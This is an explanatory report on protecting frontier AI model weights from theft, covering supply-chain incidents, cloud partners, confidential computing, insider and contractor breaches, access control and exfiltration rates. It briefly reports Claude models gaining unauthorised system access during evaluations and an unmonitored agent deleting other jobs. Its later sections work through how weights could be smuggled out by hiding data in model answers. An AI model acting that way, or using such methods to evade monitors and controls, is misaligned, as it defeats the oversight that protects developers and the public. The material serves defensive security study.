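OpenAI's Axios incident is useful to trace backwards because the company published the cause. Its workflow used a floating tag, a label that can point to different code over time, and set no minimum age for new packages. The table traces the incident from the certificate back to the maintainer's computer. Its estimates of the kind of work involved do not come from OpenAI.

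| What made the attack possible | What would have stopped it | Cost in engineering speed |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate was available to a job that ran outside code | Sign apps in a separate job that installs no outside packages | Some work to set up, and an extra step in each release |
| The package ran code during installation | Block installation scripts by default | Engineers must approve the packages that need them |
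| The workflow accepted a package that was less than three hours old | Refuse packages less than a day old | New features and security fixes arrive a day late |
| The workflow used a floating tag | Specify the exact version of the code, and of everything it installs | Someone must approve every update |
| The attackers controlled the maintainer's computer | Nothing that OpenAI could do alone | None |

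Setting a minimum age for new releases seems to give the most protection for the effort. The poisoned Axios release was up for about three hours and both of LiteLLM's malicious releases were gone from PyPI in less than a day, so a one-day wait would have outlasted all three. Most engineers would hardly notice the delay. Pinning exact versions is stricter but takes more work. For example, if a project has 400 dependencies with one update each per month, and each update takes five minutes to check, the checks take about 33 hours a month.

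Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a serious flaw that attackers are already using. A company needs a quick way to make exceptions, and someone has to check that an urgent "security fix" is real. A delay also works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Outside researchers can examine packages without waiting for victims, but LiteLLM's March malware was discovered only because a machine crashed. If every company waited a day, some attacks would probably take longer to find. Malware that stays inactive for a month would get past a one-day wait anyway.

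Separating the signing job from outside code protects better against a patient attacker than a minimum package age does, because it works even if nobody has discovered the malware. But it protects only the certificate, and the build machine may hold other secrets. A company that can do both should start with the minimum age, which takes little more than a settings change, and apply it to every laptop and build machine. OpenAI's second incident happened because two devices had not yet received that change.

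### Hardware suppliers

Servers, chips and network equipment also arrive with firmware, the built-in code that runs a device. Some firmware starts before the operating system does. If someone tampers with firmware at the factory or during delivery, security software on the machine may never detect the change, and erasing the disk may not remove it.

Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors. This protects hardware on its way from the manufacturer to the company, mainly by keeping out counterfeit parts and unknown resellers. It does little if an attacker has compromised a vendor on the list or recruited one of its employees. A company can check that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, but this doesn't help if the attacker can use the manufacturer's signing key.

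Replacing bad hardware is also much slower than replacing bad software. A registry can withdraw a package in minutes, but a company that discovers a flaw in thousands of servers may have to keep running them for months while it waits for replacements. Few companies make the chips used to train frontier models, so a developer that loses confidence in its supplier may have no other supplier to switch to.

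Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce supply chain assurance at the third of their five security levels and add compartmentalised supply chains at the highest levels. They advise companies that may need the highest levels to start planning supply chain verification now, because it can take years. States are best placed to tamper with hardware, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover their targeted operations. Anthropic's vendor list is therefore mainly a precaution against fakes and careless suppliers.

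## Cloud services and data-centre partners

Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic has to protect its weights on machines it doesn't own. An attacker might reach those machines over the internet, through a wrong setting in Anthropic's cloud account, or with help from someone at the cloud company. Anthropic also lets outside contractors use its models, and in April 2026 it learned that a few of them had gained access to models their work didn't require.

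### Servers, internal tools and storage settings

A model-hosting interface must be reachable from the internet because customers use it. It checks the key that comes with each request, passes the text to a machine that holds the weights, and returns the reply. A flaw in the software that handles requests may let an attacker run code on the machine where that software runs. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the weights on separate machines and allowing as little traffic as possible between the two groups.

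Internal tools, such as dashboards for training runs, often have weaker defences because their builders expected only colleagues to use them. Outsiders can reach a tool if staff open it to the internet, for example to check a run from home.

An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the developer misconfigures its cloud storage. Each storage area in a cloud account has a policy listing who may read it, and one wrong line can open the area to every employee or to the public. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic proposed to define all new production infrastructure in code. A change in permissions then appears as a line of text, which the security team can review before it takes effect. Regular audits look for any incorrect settings that remain. Anthropic also restricts where staff may store weights, since a copy in a forgotten test area has only that area's protection.

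Attackers can also log in with stolen cloud credentials. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document, lists two controls against this. People with privileged cloud access must reauthenticate every hour, and the cloud rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. An intruder working through an employee's laptop may pass the location check, just as they may pass device health checks. Anthropic named ten controls that protect weights but redacted caveats on six without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether these two have exceptions.

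### How a developer and its cloud provider divide the work

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes two arrangements. In the first, the developer rents machines, storage and networks and builds its own service on them. In the second, the cloud company runs the service and sells access to the model, as Amazon does through Bedrock and Google through Vertex AI. The table shows the usual division of responsibility, though contracts vary.

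| Layer | Developer rents machines | Cloud company sells access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and the software that shares machines among customers | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Operating system and model-serving software | Developer | Mostly the cloud company |
| Customers' accounts and keys | Developer | Cloud company |
| Permissions on the stored weights | Developer | Depends on the contract |

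The second arrangement gives the developer fewer settings to get wrong but less control. In both, the developer depends on the cloud company for the bottom layer and can't inspect most of that layer for itself.

A cloud company that bars its staff from logging in to customers' machines can still leave them access through the control plane, the administrative tools that can shut down a machine, duplicate it or change its security policies. Someone who can duplicate a running machine may not need to log in to the original. Amazon designed its Nitro System to prevent operator access entirely, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party verified this. They add that such restrictions are generally hard for outsiders to check.

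### Where the weights sit unencrypted

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network but not during use, because the chips have to multiply the unencrypted numbers. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

A server typically decrypts the weights file in its main memory, then copies the weights to the memory of its AI chips. Without special protection, the company that supplies the server can read anything in main memory, according to *Security Model*, a description of the AI developer Cohere's hosted service.

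There are many such copies. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and each chip has room for 100 gigabytes of weights. One working copy then needs at least ten chips. A fleet of 20,000 chips could hold 2,000 copies in dozens of buildings, and a thief needs to steal only one of them.

### What ASL-3 requires of partners

Anthropic's policy requires it to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also reviews major deployment contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic says partners must have security controls equivalent to its own and names nine of these controls. It doesn't define them, so the right-hand column gives their usual purpose.

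| Control at the partner | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | An outsider logging in with a stolen password |
| Multi-party code review | One engineer making a harmful change alone |
| Role-based access | Staff reaching systems their jobs don't require |
| Integrity verification | Tampering with software or model files |
| Logical separation | One customer's programs reaching another's data |
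| Insider threat protections | Theft or sabotage by the partner's own staff |
| Audit logging | Access that leaves no record |
| Penetration testing | Flaws that nobody has looked for |
| Access approval for model deployments | Someone starting a new copy of the model without permission |

The list omits egress limits, although Anthropic considers them its most distinctive control. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic introduces it with "including", but a partner could satisfy all nine items and still let a terabyte leave its network in an afternoon. The list also doesn't specifically require machines to resist physical tampering.

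According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security maturity varies.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and shields from everything else, including the operating system. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program.

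The developer needs to know that it is sending weights to a real enclave running the right software, and not to an imitation. The hardware proves this through a process known as attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights arrive encrypted, and the enclave has to earn the key:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software in it.
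2. The hardware signs a document that contains these fingerprints and a temporary public key belonging to the enclave.
3. A separate key management system, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
4. If they match, the system encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read it.

The enclave then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. A cloud employee who copies the stored file gets unreadable data, and so does an intruder who takes over the host machine and reads its memory.

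Protecting the main processor isn't enough, because the weights also pass through the AI chips' memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can form their own enclave and decrypt data internally. Engineers can attach a chip without this feature to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe that approach as "not airtight".

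### What confidential computing leaves open

An enclave protects the weights only if the decryption key is safe. If the developer keeps the key in its account on the cloud company's key management system, which is the easiest option, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the key policy, grant themselves the right to decrypt, and read the stored weights without touching an enclave. The developer can avoid this by running its own key system elsewhere, but it then has to build and defend that system, which is hard to do well. The developer can also generate the key inside an enclave and never let it out. RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require this, along with enclaves that resist physical attack and software that someone has audited and signed.

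The software inside the enclave is another weak point because it decrypts the weights. A hidden function or a bug could leak them. The developer and the cloud company can both read the source code, but whoever compiles it could add code of their own. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the program separately and checks that the results are identical. The build machine still needs protection from poisoned packages like those that reached OpenAI in 2026.

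The enclave does not protect copies of the weights stored outside it. If training takes place on ordinary machines, the finished weights exist there unencrypted before anyone prepares them for the enclave, and a badly kept backup would let an attacker steal them without breaching the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave out of their analysis the links between AI chips, which large models depend on.

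Outsiders have trouble checking whether a working system matches its description. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, criticises Google's version because Google publishes neither the source code nor a program file to inspect. It describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. Anthropic announced that paper in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, where it said it was researching and building the technology. This doesn't show how much of Anthropic's hosting used enclaves then or uses them now.

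Developers may soon rely on enclaves much more. NVIDIA has proposed a design that would let customers run a developer's private model in their own buildings while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. That would put copies of the weights in many more places, some with weaker physical security than a large cloud company's data centres. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027.

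### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, a critic argued that the company was probably violating its own policy. The policy promises strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are large companies with AI businesses of their own, and Claude's availability in many regions suggested that its weights were stored in many of their ordinary data centres. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team could get almost unlimited physical access to a server, falsify the records and extract the weights.

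The critic thought such a theft was unlikely. The critic's personal guess was that there was around a 6% chance that any of the three would find an attempt worth the risk within a year. The complaint was that Anthropic had made a specific promise that covered capable rivals whether or not they were likely to attack.

An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners in question, but could not discuss particular partnerships. Others doubted that a cloud company would steal from a customer, since if caught it would face criminal charges and lose the trust its business depends on. The critic responded that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite the consequences.

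A second Anthropic employee initially said the scenario was out of scope, because the May 2025 revision excludes sophisticated insiders and "insider" can include people with access at partner companies. The critic thought this definition was too broad. They estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights.

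In that exchange, the employee read the policy differently, taking "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, but couldn't explain why the policy instead refers to access to "systems that process model weights". On the employee's reading, the standard does cover a partner's technician who can touch the server but has no permission to use the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, though the employee hadn't made that decision or followed all the details of how the company vetted partners' controls.

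The critic thought this revived the original complaint, because if those technicians are covered, Anthropic has to be able to stop them, even when they are following orders from executives who have no authorised access. Another participant replied that being near a server doesn't give anyone access to its data, and cited Amazon's Nitro System, which has no administrator account that can bypass the controls. The critic responded that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and read Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing as implying that data centres were not yet good enough.

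### Wording and missing facts

The dispute is partly about what the policy means. Anthropic attaches its footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", which supports the critic's view that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. But the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems, not by permission to use weights, so read literally it could include a partner's technician, if "insider" covers partners at all. Anthropic also promises protection against "most attackers", so it could argue that one unusual theft by the building's owner wouldn't breach the standard.

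If partners' staff count as insiders, Anthropic's promise doesn't cover threats from many people it doesn't employ or supervise. If they don't count, the company has to defend against people who can open the servers. Under the policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive can settle unintended ambiguities, and the company will aim to clarify them in the next update. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the 2026 risk report still covers corporate espionage and still excludes sophisticated insiders.

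Whether a technician could actually get the weights depends on facts rather than definitions: which machines use enclaves, whether those enclaves resist physical attack, who can change the control plane, and whether Anthropic has records that a partner's executives can't alter. None of this is public in enough detail to judge. The critic has shown that the policy's natural reading sets a demanding test, but not that Anthropic fails it. Amazon's design is good evidence that a lone employee with a login couldn't get the weights. It is weaker evidence that a team with tools, time and an executive's backing couldn't, and it isn't evidence about Google or Microsoft.

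### The contractor platform breach

Outside services can give people unauthorised access to a model without exposing its weights. Data-labelling vendors, for example, supply people to rate and correct a model's answers. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at such vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. The contractors used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August risk report, says the route stayed open for several weeks.

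For about two of those weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken weights or reached customer data or its core networks.

The company responded quickly but was slow to detect the breach, which it learned about from an outsider. Limiting each contractor's key to the models they needed would probably have prevented access to Mythos Preview. An alert for requests outside assigned work might have revealed the misuse earlier. Stolen keys can do more damage when a hosted service also stores customers' files, as Fireworks did.

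The same platforms had a larger problem that required no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use turned off the biological classifiers for all contractor traffic. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting also stopped the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing those records could have noticed the problem.

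Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

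Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. RAND gives low scores to non-state attackers who plant job candidates, but those scores concern progress towards the weights. It is much easier to get hired to chat with an unfiltered model than to work near its weights, and while the job lasts, it provides some of what a weight thief would want.

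Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low while this gap was still open. The company has since raised the rating to low, explaining that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

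## Moving through the network and gaining privileges

An attacker who has stolen an employee's login, or has malware running on a build machine, usually starts with the rights of one ordinary account. That account can read internal documents and run test programs, but it can't open the weights. The attacker still has to find where the weights are stored, connect to that storage over the network, and act as a person or program allowed to read them.

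### What an intruder finds with one account

An intruder who takes over an account gets every permission it holds, including ones its owner has forgotten. Permissions pile up because people keep their old ones when they change teams, and because managers in a hurry give a whole group access when only one member needs it.

An attacker who controls one account can use stored credentials to get into others. Engineers leave programs' keys in scripts, configuration files and chat messages, where anyone who can read them can use them. It is safer to have a separate service give each program a short-lived credential when the program starts, so there is no lasting key to find.

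Teams often let several programs share one service account, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose one program writes logs, another reads training data and a third loads the weights. If they share an account, that account needs permission to do all three, and a flaw in the logging program can expose the weights. Sharing also makes investigations harder, because the records show the account's name but not which program used it.

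On a flat network, any machine can try to connect to any other, so an intruder on a salesperson's laptop can reach the sign-in page of a storage server. The intruder can then try every credential they have found so far.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Some companies also rely on intruders not knowing where to look. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 a group that included an Anthropic contractor gained access to Mythos Preview. The group guessed the model's location partly by using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor.

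This may be the contractor breach Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Both incidents involved contractors, Mythos Preview and a vendor's systems, and both came to light in April, but neither Fortune nor The Next Web connects them. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors got access through the vendor environment, not the interface customers use.

The access-control gap that Anthropic disclosed therefore concerned the use of internal models, not the theft of weights. It still clearly fits the company's fifth vector, since people with legitimate but limited access expanded that access. Hiding a model's location protects it only until someone guesses or leaks the location, so a safer server checks on every request whether the key is allowed to use the model.

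In the other failure described in the August report, contractor traffic went without biological classifiers for eleven months. This opened no new route into Anthropic's systems, but the company said that finding it suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. Forgotten permissions arise in much the same way, when someone chooses a setting for one purpose and nobody looks at it again.

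### Mapping who and what can reach the weights

An analyst can find such permissions by working backwards from the weights. The storage area's policy lists the accounts, belonging to people or programs, that may read it. The analyst then asks who can change that list, change the code those programs run, or reset those people's logins. Each answer adds accounts, and the analyst repeats the questions for those.

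The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody appears in more than one row.

| Route to the weights | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the storage area | 12 | 9 |
| Power to change that permission | 5 | 1 |
| Power to change code that runs with that permission | 45 | 2 |
| Power to reset the login of someone in the rows above | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **70** | **12** |

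A company that looks only at the policy counts 21 accounts, while the map shows 82. Most of the difference comes from engineers who have never asked for the weights and may not know that their code runs on a machine that loads them.

The nine programs in the top row are just as easy to overlook. Hosting servers load the weights whenever they start, evaluation jobs read them to test the model, and a deployment tool copies them to new data centres. Much of this happens at night, when nobody is there to request or grant permission. Anthropic describes its two-party control as a rule for "any employee needing access to model weights" and doesn't say how it restricts programs. An intruder who takes over a program with permanent access might never have to make a request that a second person would see. For those routes, the review of code changes has to provide the protection that two-party control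 provides when people need access.

Outsiders almost never see such a map. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that developers tell regulators approximately how many people can send requests to an internal model, how many can fine-tune it, and how many can read its weights. The last count would include access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might guard less carefully once customers stop using them. They also want a count of the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

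Delaney and colleagues recommend sending these figures in a confidential annex because details of insider defences could help a malicious insider. Even a confidential count would help with the dispute over Anthropic's insider footnote, whose critics didn't know how many employees it left out. But the regulator would have to ask which rows the count covers, because "people with access to the weights" could accurately mean either 12 or 70 people in the example.

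### Closing routes

The simplest response to the map is to eliminate some of its routes by removing permissions that accounts don't need. Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions its current work requires. A company can compare the permissions an account holds with the ones it has used in the past 90 days, and remove the unused ones. Some of those removals will be wrong, because a researcher may need an old dataset once a year. People therefore need a quick way to get a permission back. If that takes a week, they will request more permissions than they need and keep them.

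Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks unapproved traffic between them. An intruder on one machine in a flat network of 1,000 can try to connect to the other 999, but only to 99 if the network is split into ten closed zones of 100. In practice, zones need some connections between them, and the tools that update or monitor every machine can usually reach every zone, so those tools should have the same protection as the most sensitive zone.

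The separation between network segments also weakens as engineers add exceptions. In its April 2026 account of Mythos Preview's risks, Anthropic describes automatic tests that run when staff change infrastructure code. The tests check that machines can't send each other traffic if they aren't supposed to. They catch a bad change before it takes effect, but only if someone has written a test that covers it.

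Time limits are useful for permissions that people need only occasionally. Suppose a researcher works with the weights for four hours a week. If the researcher's account has permanent access, an intruder who takes it over at a random moment can read the weights straight away. If the permission exists only during those four hours, the chance of finding it active is 4 in 168, or about 2.4%. Otherwise, the intruder can wait for the next session or submit a new request, but either takes time and gives the security team another chance to notice.

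### Logs and decoys

Every machine keeps some record of what happens on it, but an intruder who controls the machine may be able to delete that record. Centralised logging immediately sends a copy to a separate system with different administrators. It also lets analysts compare records from different machines. A sign-in from a laptop, a connection to a test server and a new use of a service key may each look normal until an analyst sees that they happened within five minutes of each other.

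Collecting everything doesn't ensure that the useful records are there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose matching each attack vector to the records that would reveal it. They write about products built on language models, but the method also suits an internal network:

| Intruder's step | Record that could reveal it | Harmless explanation |
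|---|---|---|
| Looking for systems | One account contacts many machines for the first time | A new employee, or a tool that takes inventory |
| Using a credential found in a file | A program's key signs in from a laptop | An engineer fixing the program |
| Gaining rights | Someone adds an account to a privileged group | A change of team |
| Reading the weights | An account reads them for the first time | A new evaluation job |

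The right-hand column shows why detection is hard. If a company has 50,000 sign-ins a day and its alarm wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff must investigate 50 false alarms a day, perhaps for years before a real one comes.

Honeypots are fake servers, files or credentials used as decoys. No one has a legitimate reason to touch them, so almost any use deserves attention. They produce few false alarms, though a curious employee can still cause one. Anthropic lists honeypots among its monitoring measures. If an intruder finds 100 keys, five of them decoys, and tries ten at random, the chance of using at least one decoy is about 42%. An intruder who already knows which key to use will probably miss all five.

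### Two-party control, step by step

These measures reduce the number of routes, but some people must still be able to work with the weights. Anthropic's two-party control handles a request in four steps:

1. The employee signs in with a physical security key. A stolen password is not enough.
2. The employee writes a justification, which gives the approver something to question and investigators something to check later.
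3. A second person authorises the request when it is made. Approval from last month doesn't count.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

Anthropic also requires explicit approval for any device that signs in to systems containing weights. An intruder therefore needs control of an approved device as well as someone's identity, and then needs another person to agree.

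The control also helps with monitoring, because a security team can read a dozen requests for the weights but not 50,000 sign-ins a day. If an employee accesses the weights without a matching request, that alone is suspicious.

Expiry ends the permission to read the file, but it does not remove a copy the intruder made while the permission lasted. Caps on outgoing data have to stop the intruder from sending that copy out.

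### How two-party control fails

Approvers get used to saying yes because, in a year of honest requests, refusing one only delays a colleague. They also get no practice at recognising a false request. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the same problem with coding assistants: its staff review commands with little caution, and most automatically approve code changes and simple commands. People probably take more care over requests for weights, which are rarer and more serious, but they have the same incentive to approve them.

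An intruder who has hijacked one account can exploit this without taking over a second. The request comes from a familiar colleague's account and gives a plausible reason. An approver who calls the colleague, instead of replying in the same chat, will probably discover the fraud. The security team can also test approvers by submitting false requests. If approvers refuse all 20 in a year, that is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who approve 14% of false requests would still refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

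Companies often keep an emergency account that skips the second approval, so that an engineer can get in if the model stops working at three in the morning and no approver answers. This gives attackers another possible way in. The company can lock up the account's credential, alert several people whenever someone uses it, and replace it afterwards. If engineers use the account every week, they are routinely skipping the second approval. Having approvers on call around the clock would reduce the need for the account, but it would also require more approvers, whose own accounts an attacker could use.

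An attacker who compromises two accounts, one to request access and one to approve it, can defeat the control. One account is enough if it belongs to an administrator of the approval system who can add approvers or switch off the check. Those administrators belong on the access map even if they have no permission to read the weights.

Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic handles these cases. In its February report, Anthropic redacted part of its description of this control for public safety.

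### How the number of accounts changes the risk

As an illustration, if each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of *n* accounts that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 87% for 200 accounts with permanent access to the weights and 18% for 20.

Two-party control changes the calculation, because an attacker who can't deceive an approver must control two accounts at about the same time. The last row of the table assumes that the company takes a month to discover each compromise.

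| Chance in a year | 200 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 87% | 18% |
| At least two compromised | 60% | 1.7% |
| At least two compromised at the same time | 23% | 0.3% |

With two-party control among 200 people, an attacker still has a 23% chance of holding two accounts at once, which is higher than the chance of compromising a single account among 20 people. A company that introduces two-party control without shortening the list of eligible people gets much less protection than it could.

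The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that accounts are compromised independently. Employees use the same sign-in system, similar laptops and many of the same software packages, so one flaw can expose all of them. Suppose half of each account's risk comes from a shared flaw that has a 0.5% chance each year of exposing all 20 accounts together. The chance of at least one compromise in a year falls from 18% to 10%, because compromises now tend to come in the same year. But the chance of two at the same time doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6%, almost entirely because of the shared flaw. Giving approvers a separate sign-in system would then help, while cutting the list from 20 people to ten would barely make a difference.

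Attackers also choose their targets. If only 20 people can reach the weights and outsiders can work out who they are, each of them may attract more attention. If each then has a 3% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 46%. That is still far better than 87%, but the gain is smaller than in the first calculation.

### AI agents as privileged accounts

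An AI agent that can run commands or change code has privileges, whether it uses its own account or an employee's. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, private code and weights, and that models meant to automate research will need extensive access. Anthropic says it occasionally gives Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

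An outsider might take over an agent as they would any other account, but an agent can also cause harm on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security, originally designed to stop theft, among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.

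Each agent needs its own row on the access map, with a named owner, a list of permissions and an end date. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the privilege level their models run at, whether the models can raise their own access, and how much of their code goes into use without human review. They also want developers to assess how far they can trust any model that operates some of the controls, for example by reviewing code.

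The account-count formula fits agents badly because copies of one model share the same weights. An input that misleads one copy may well mislead the others, so the formula should not treat 200 copies as 200 independent employees. For the same reason, an agent should not be the second party who approves access to the weights, particularly if another copy helped write the request.

Developers need to log what agents do at least as much as what people do. ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the agent nor the helper agents it started were monitored, and one of the helpers deleted many other jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to check this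 against.

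## Getting the data out and limiting how fast it can leave

An intruder who can read the weights on one of the developer's machines still has to copy them to a machine outside. Their size makes this harder, since a frontier model's weights can take up thousands of gigabytes, while a stolen customer database may be small enough to copy out in minutes.

### What a limit on outgoing data does

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use a model roughly like GPT-4 as their example in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They assume it has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, for a total of 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3,600 gigabytes.

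Under an egress limit, the time needed to steal a file is at least its size divided by the cap. If the cap were 10 gigabytes a day, stealing 3,600 gigabytes would take at least 360 days. This minimum is the same however the intruder got in, whereas most other controls depend on the defender having anticipated the attacker's technique.

The cap has to cover all the data leaving the building, because a thief can split the weights across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the paper's example model, each server would send only 0.36 gigabytes, which might not stand out in its records.

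A cap on outbound data slows a theft but doesn't prevent it, so someone still has to notice the theft and stop it. Even if no one does, the delay has some value, because a model that takes years to steal may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

### Anthropic's preliminary version and isolated networks

In May 2025 Anthropic described its egress controls as "preliminary" and experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much else. Anthropic did not say how close it was to this goal. It published neither the limits nor the size of its models, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

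To cap how fast data can leave, engineers have to find out what data normally leaves and why. Anthropic said this work had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Its systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual.

Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It sees egress limits as preparation for that step.

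The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put the machines that need the weights in a "weight enclave", a small isolated network inside a larger air-gapped one. This is different from the hardware enclaves used in confidential computing. Hardware limits how much data can leave the weight enclave, so the limit should hold even if nobody detects the theft. Developers can reduce what needs to leave by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only summaries of results.

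This design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use is for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. But a company that sells the same model to the public has to keep a connection open.

### Making room for customers

On a public service, the cap has to be high enough for customers to get their answers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits, for a total of 3,000 gigabytes a day. If the cap exactly matched this demand, an attacker could extract the whole example model in 1.2 days.

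A thief who used the entire allowance would leave every customer without an answer, and the company would soon notice. The thief would be safer using the spare capacity kept for busy periods, or hiding data in the answers.

The developer can lower the cap by compressing the answers before they leave and expanding them outside. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict each next piece of text, so that text it predicted well took up little space. After they adapted the model to particular topics, chat text shrank to about a tenth of its size. When they instead asked for short rewrites of solutions to maths problems, the results took up only 3–4% of the original size.

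In another experiment, a small model outside the protected environment drafted an answer and asked a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits left the environment. On easier tests, this corrected 23–72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder tests, it corrected 7–38%.

The 72% result comes from only 12 problems, and the small model corrected 67% of them by answering its own questions. On one set of competition maths problems, it did better alone. Much of the improvement therefore came from having the small model reason further, which a developer can do without sending any data across the boundary.

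Exact compression also does little against hidden data. If an answer with a hidden message reads like a normal answer, it compresses about as well, and the message is still there after expansion. Rewriting the answer is more likely to destroy the message. Rinberg and colleagues (2026) warn that an intruder could use the same methods to get more information out under a given cap.

### How long a hidden theft would take

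Hiding data inside something that looks ordinary is called steganography. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues model, an attacker already controls a server and can read the weights on it. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that the attacker also controls. Two formulas describe the theft:

days needed = compressed size / (data per user per day × attacker's accounts × usable fraction)

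chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

They assume that the attacker has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of all daily users, and can use a tenth of the text for hidden data. The daily chance of detection is 0.1%. For a text-only service, the attacker gets out:

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day

The uncompressed weights take 2.88 × 10^13 / 4.8 × 10^9 = 6,000 days to exfiltrate, or more than 16 years. The chance of going undetected for that long is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25%. If the attacker first compresses the weights 32-fold, the theft takes 187.5 days and the chance of going undetected rises to about 83%.

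The time falls much further if the service also produces images or speech:

| Average user's daily output | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 187.5 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |

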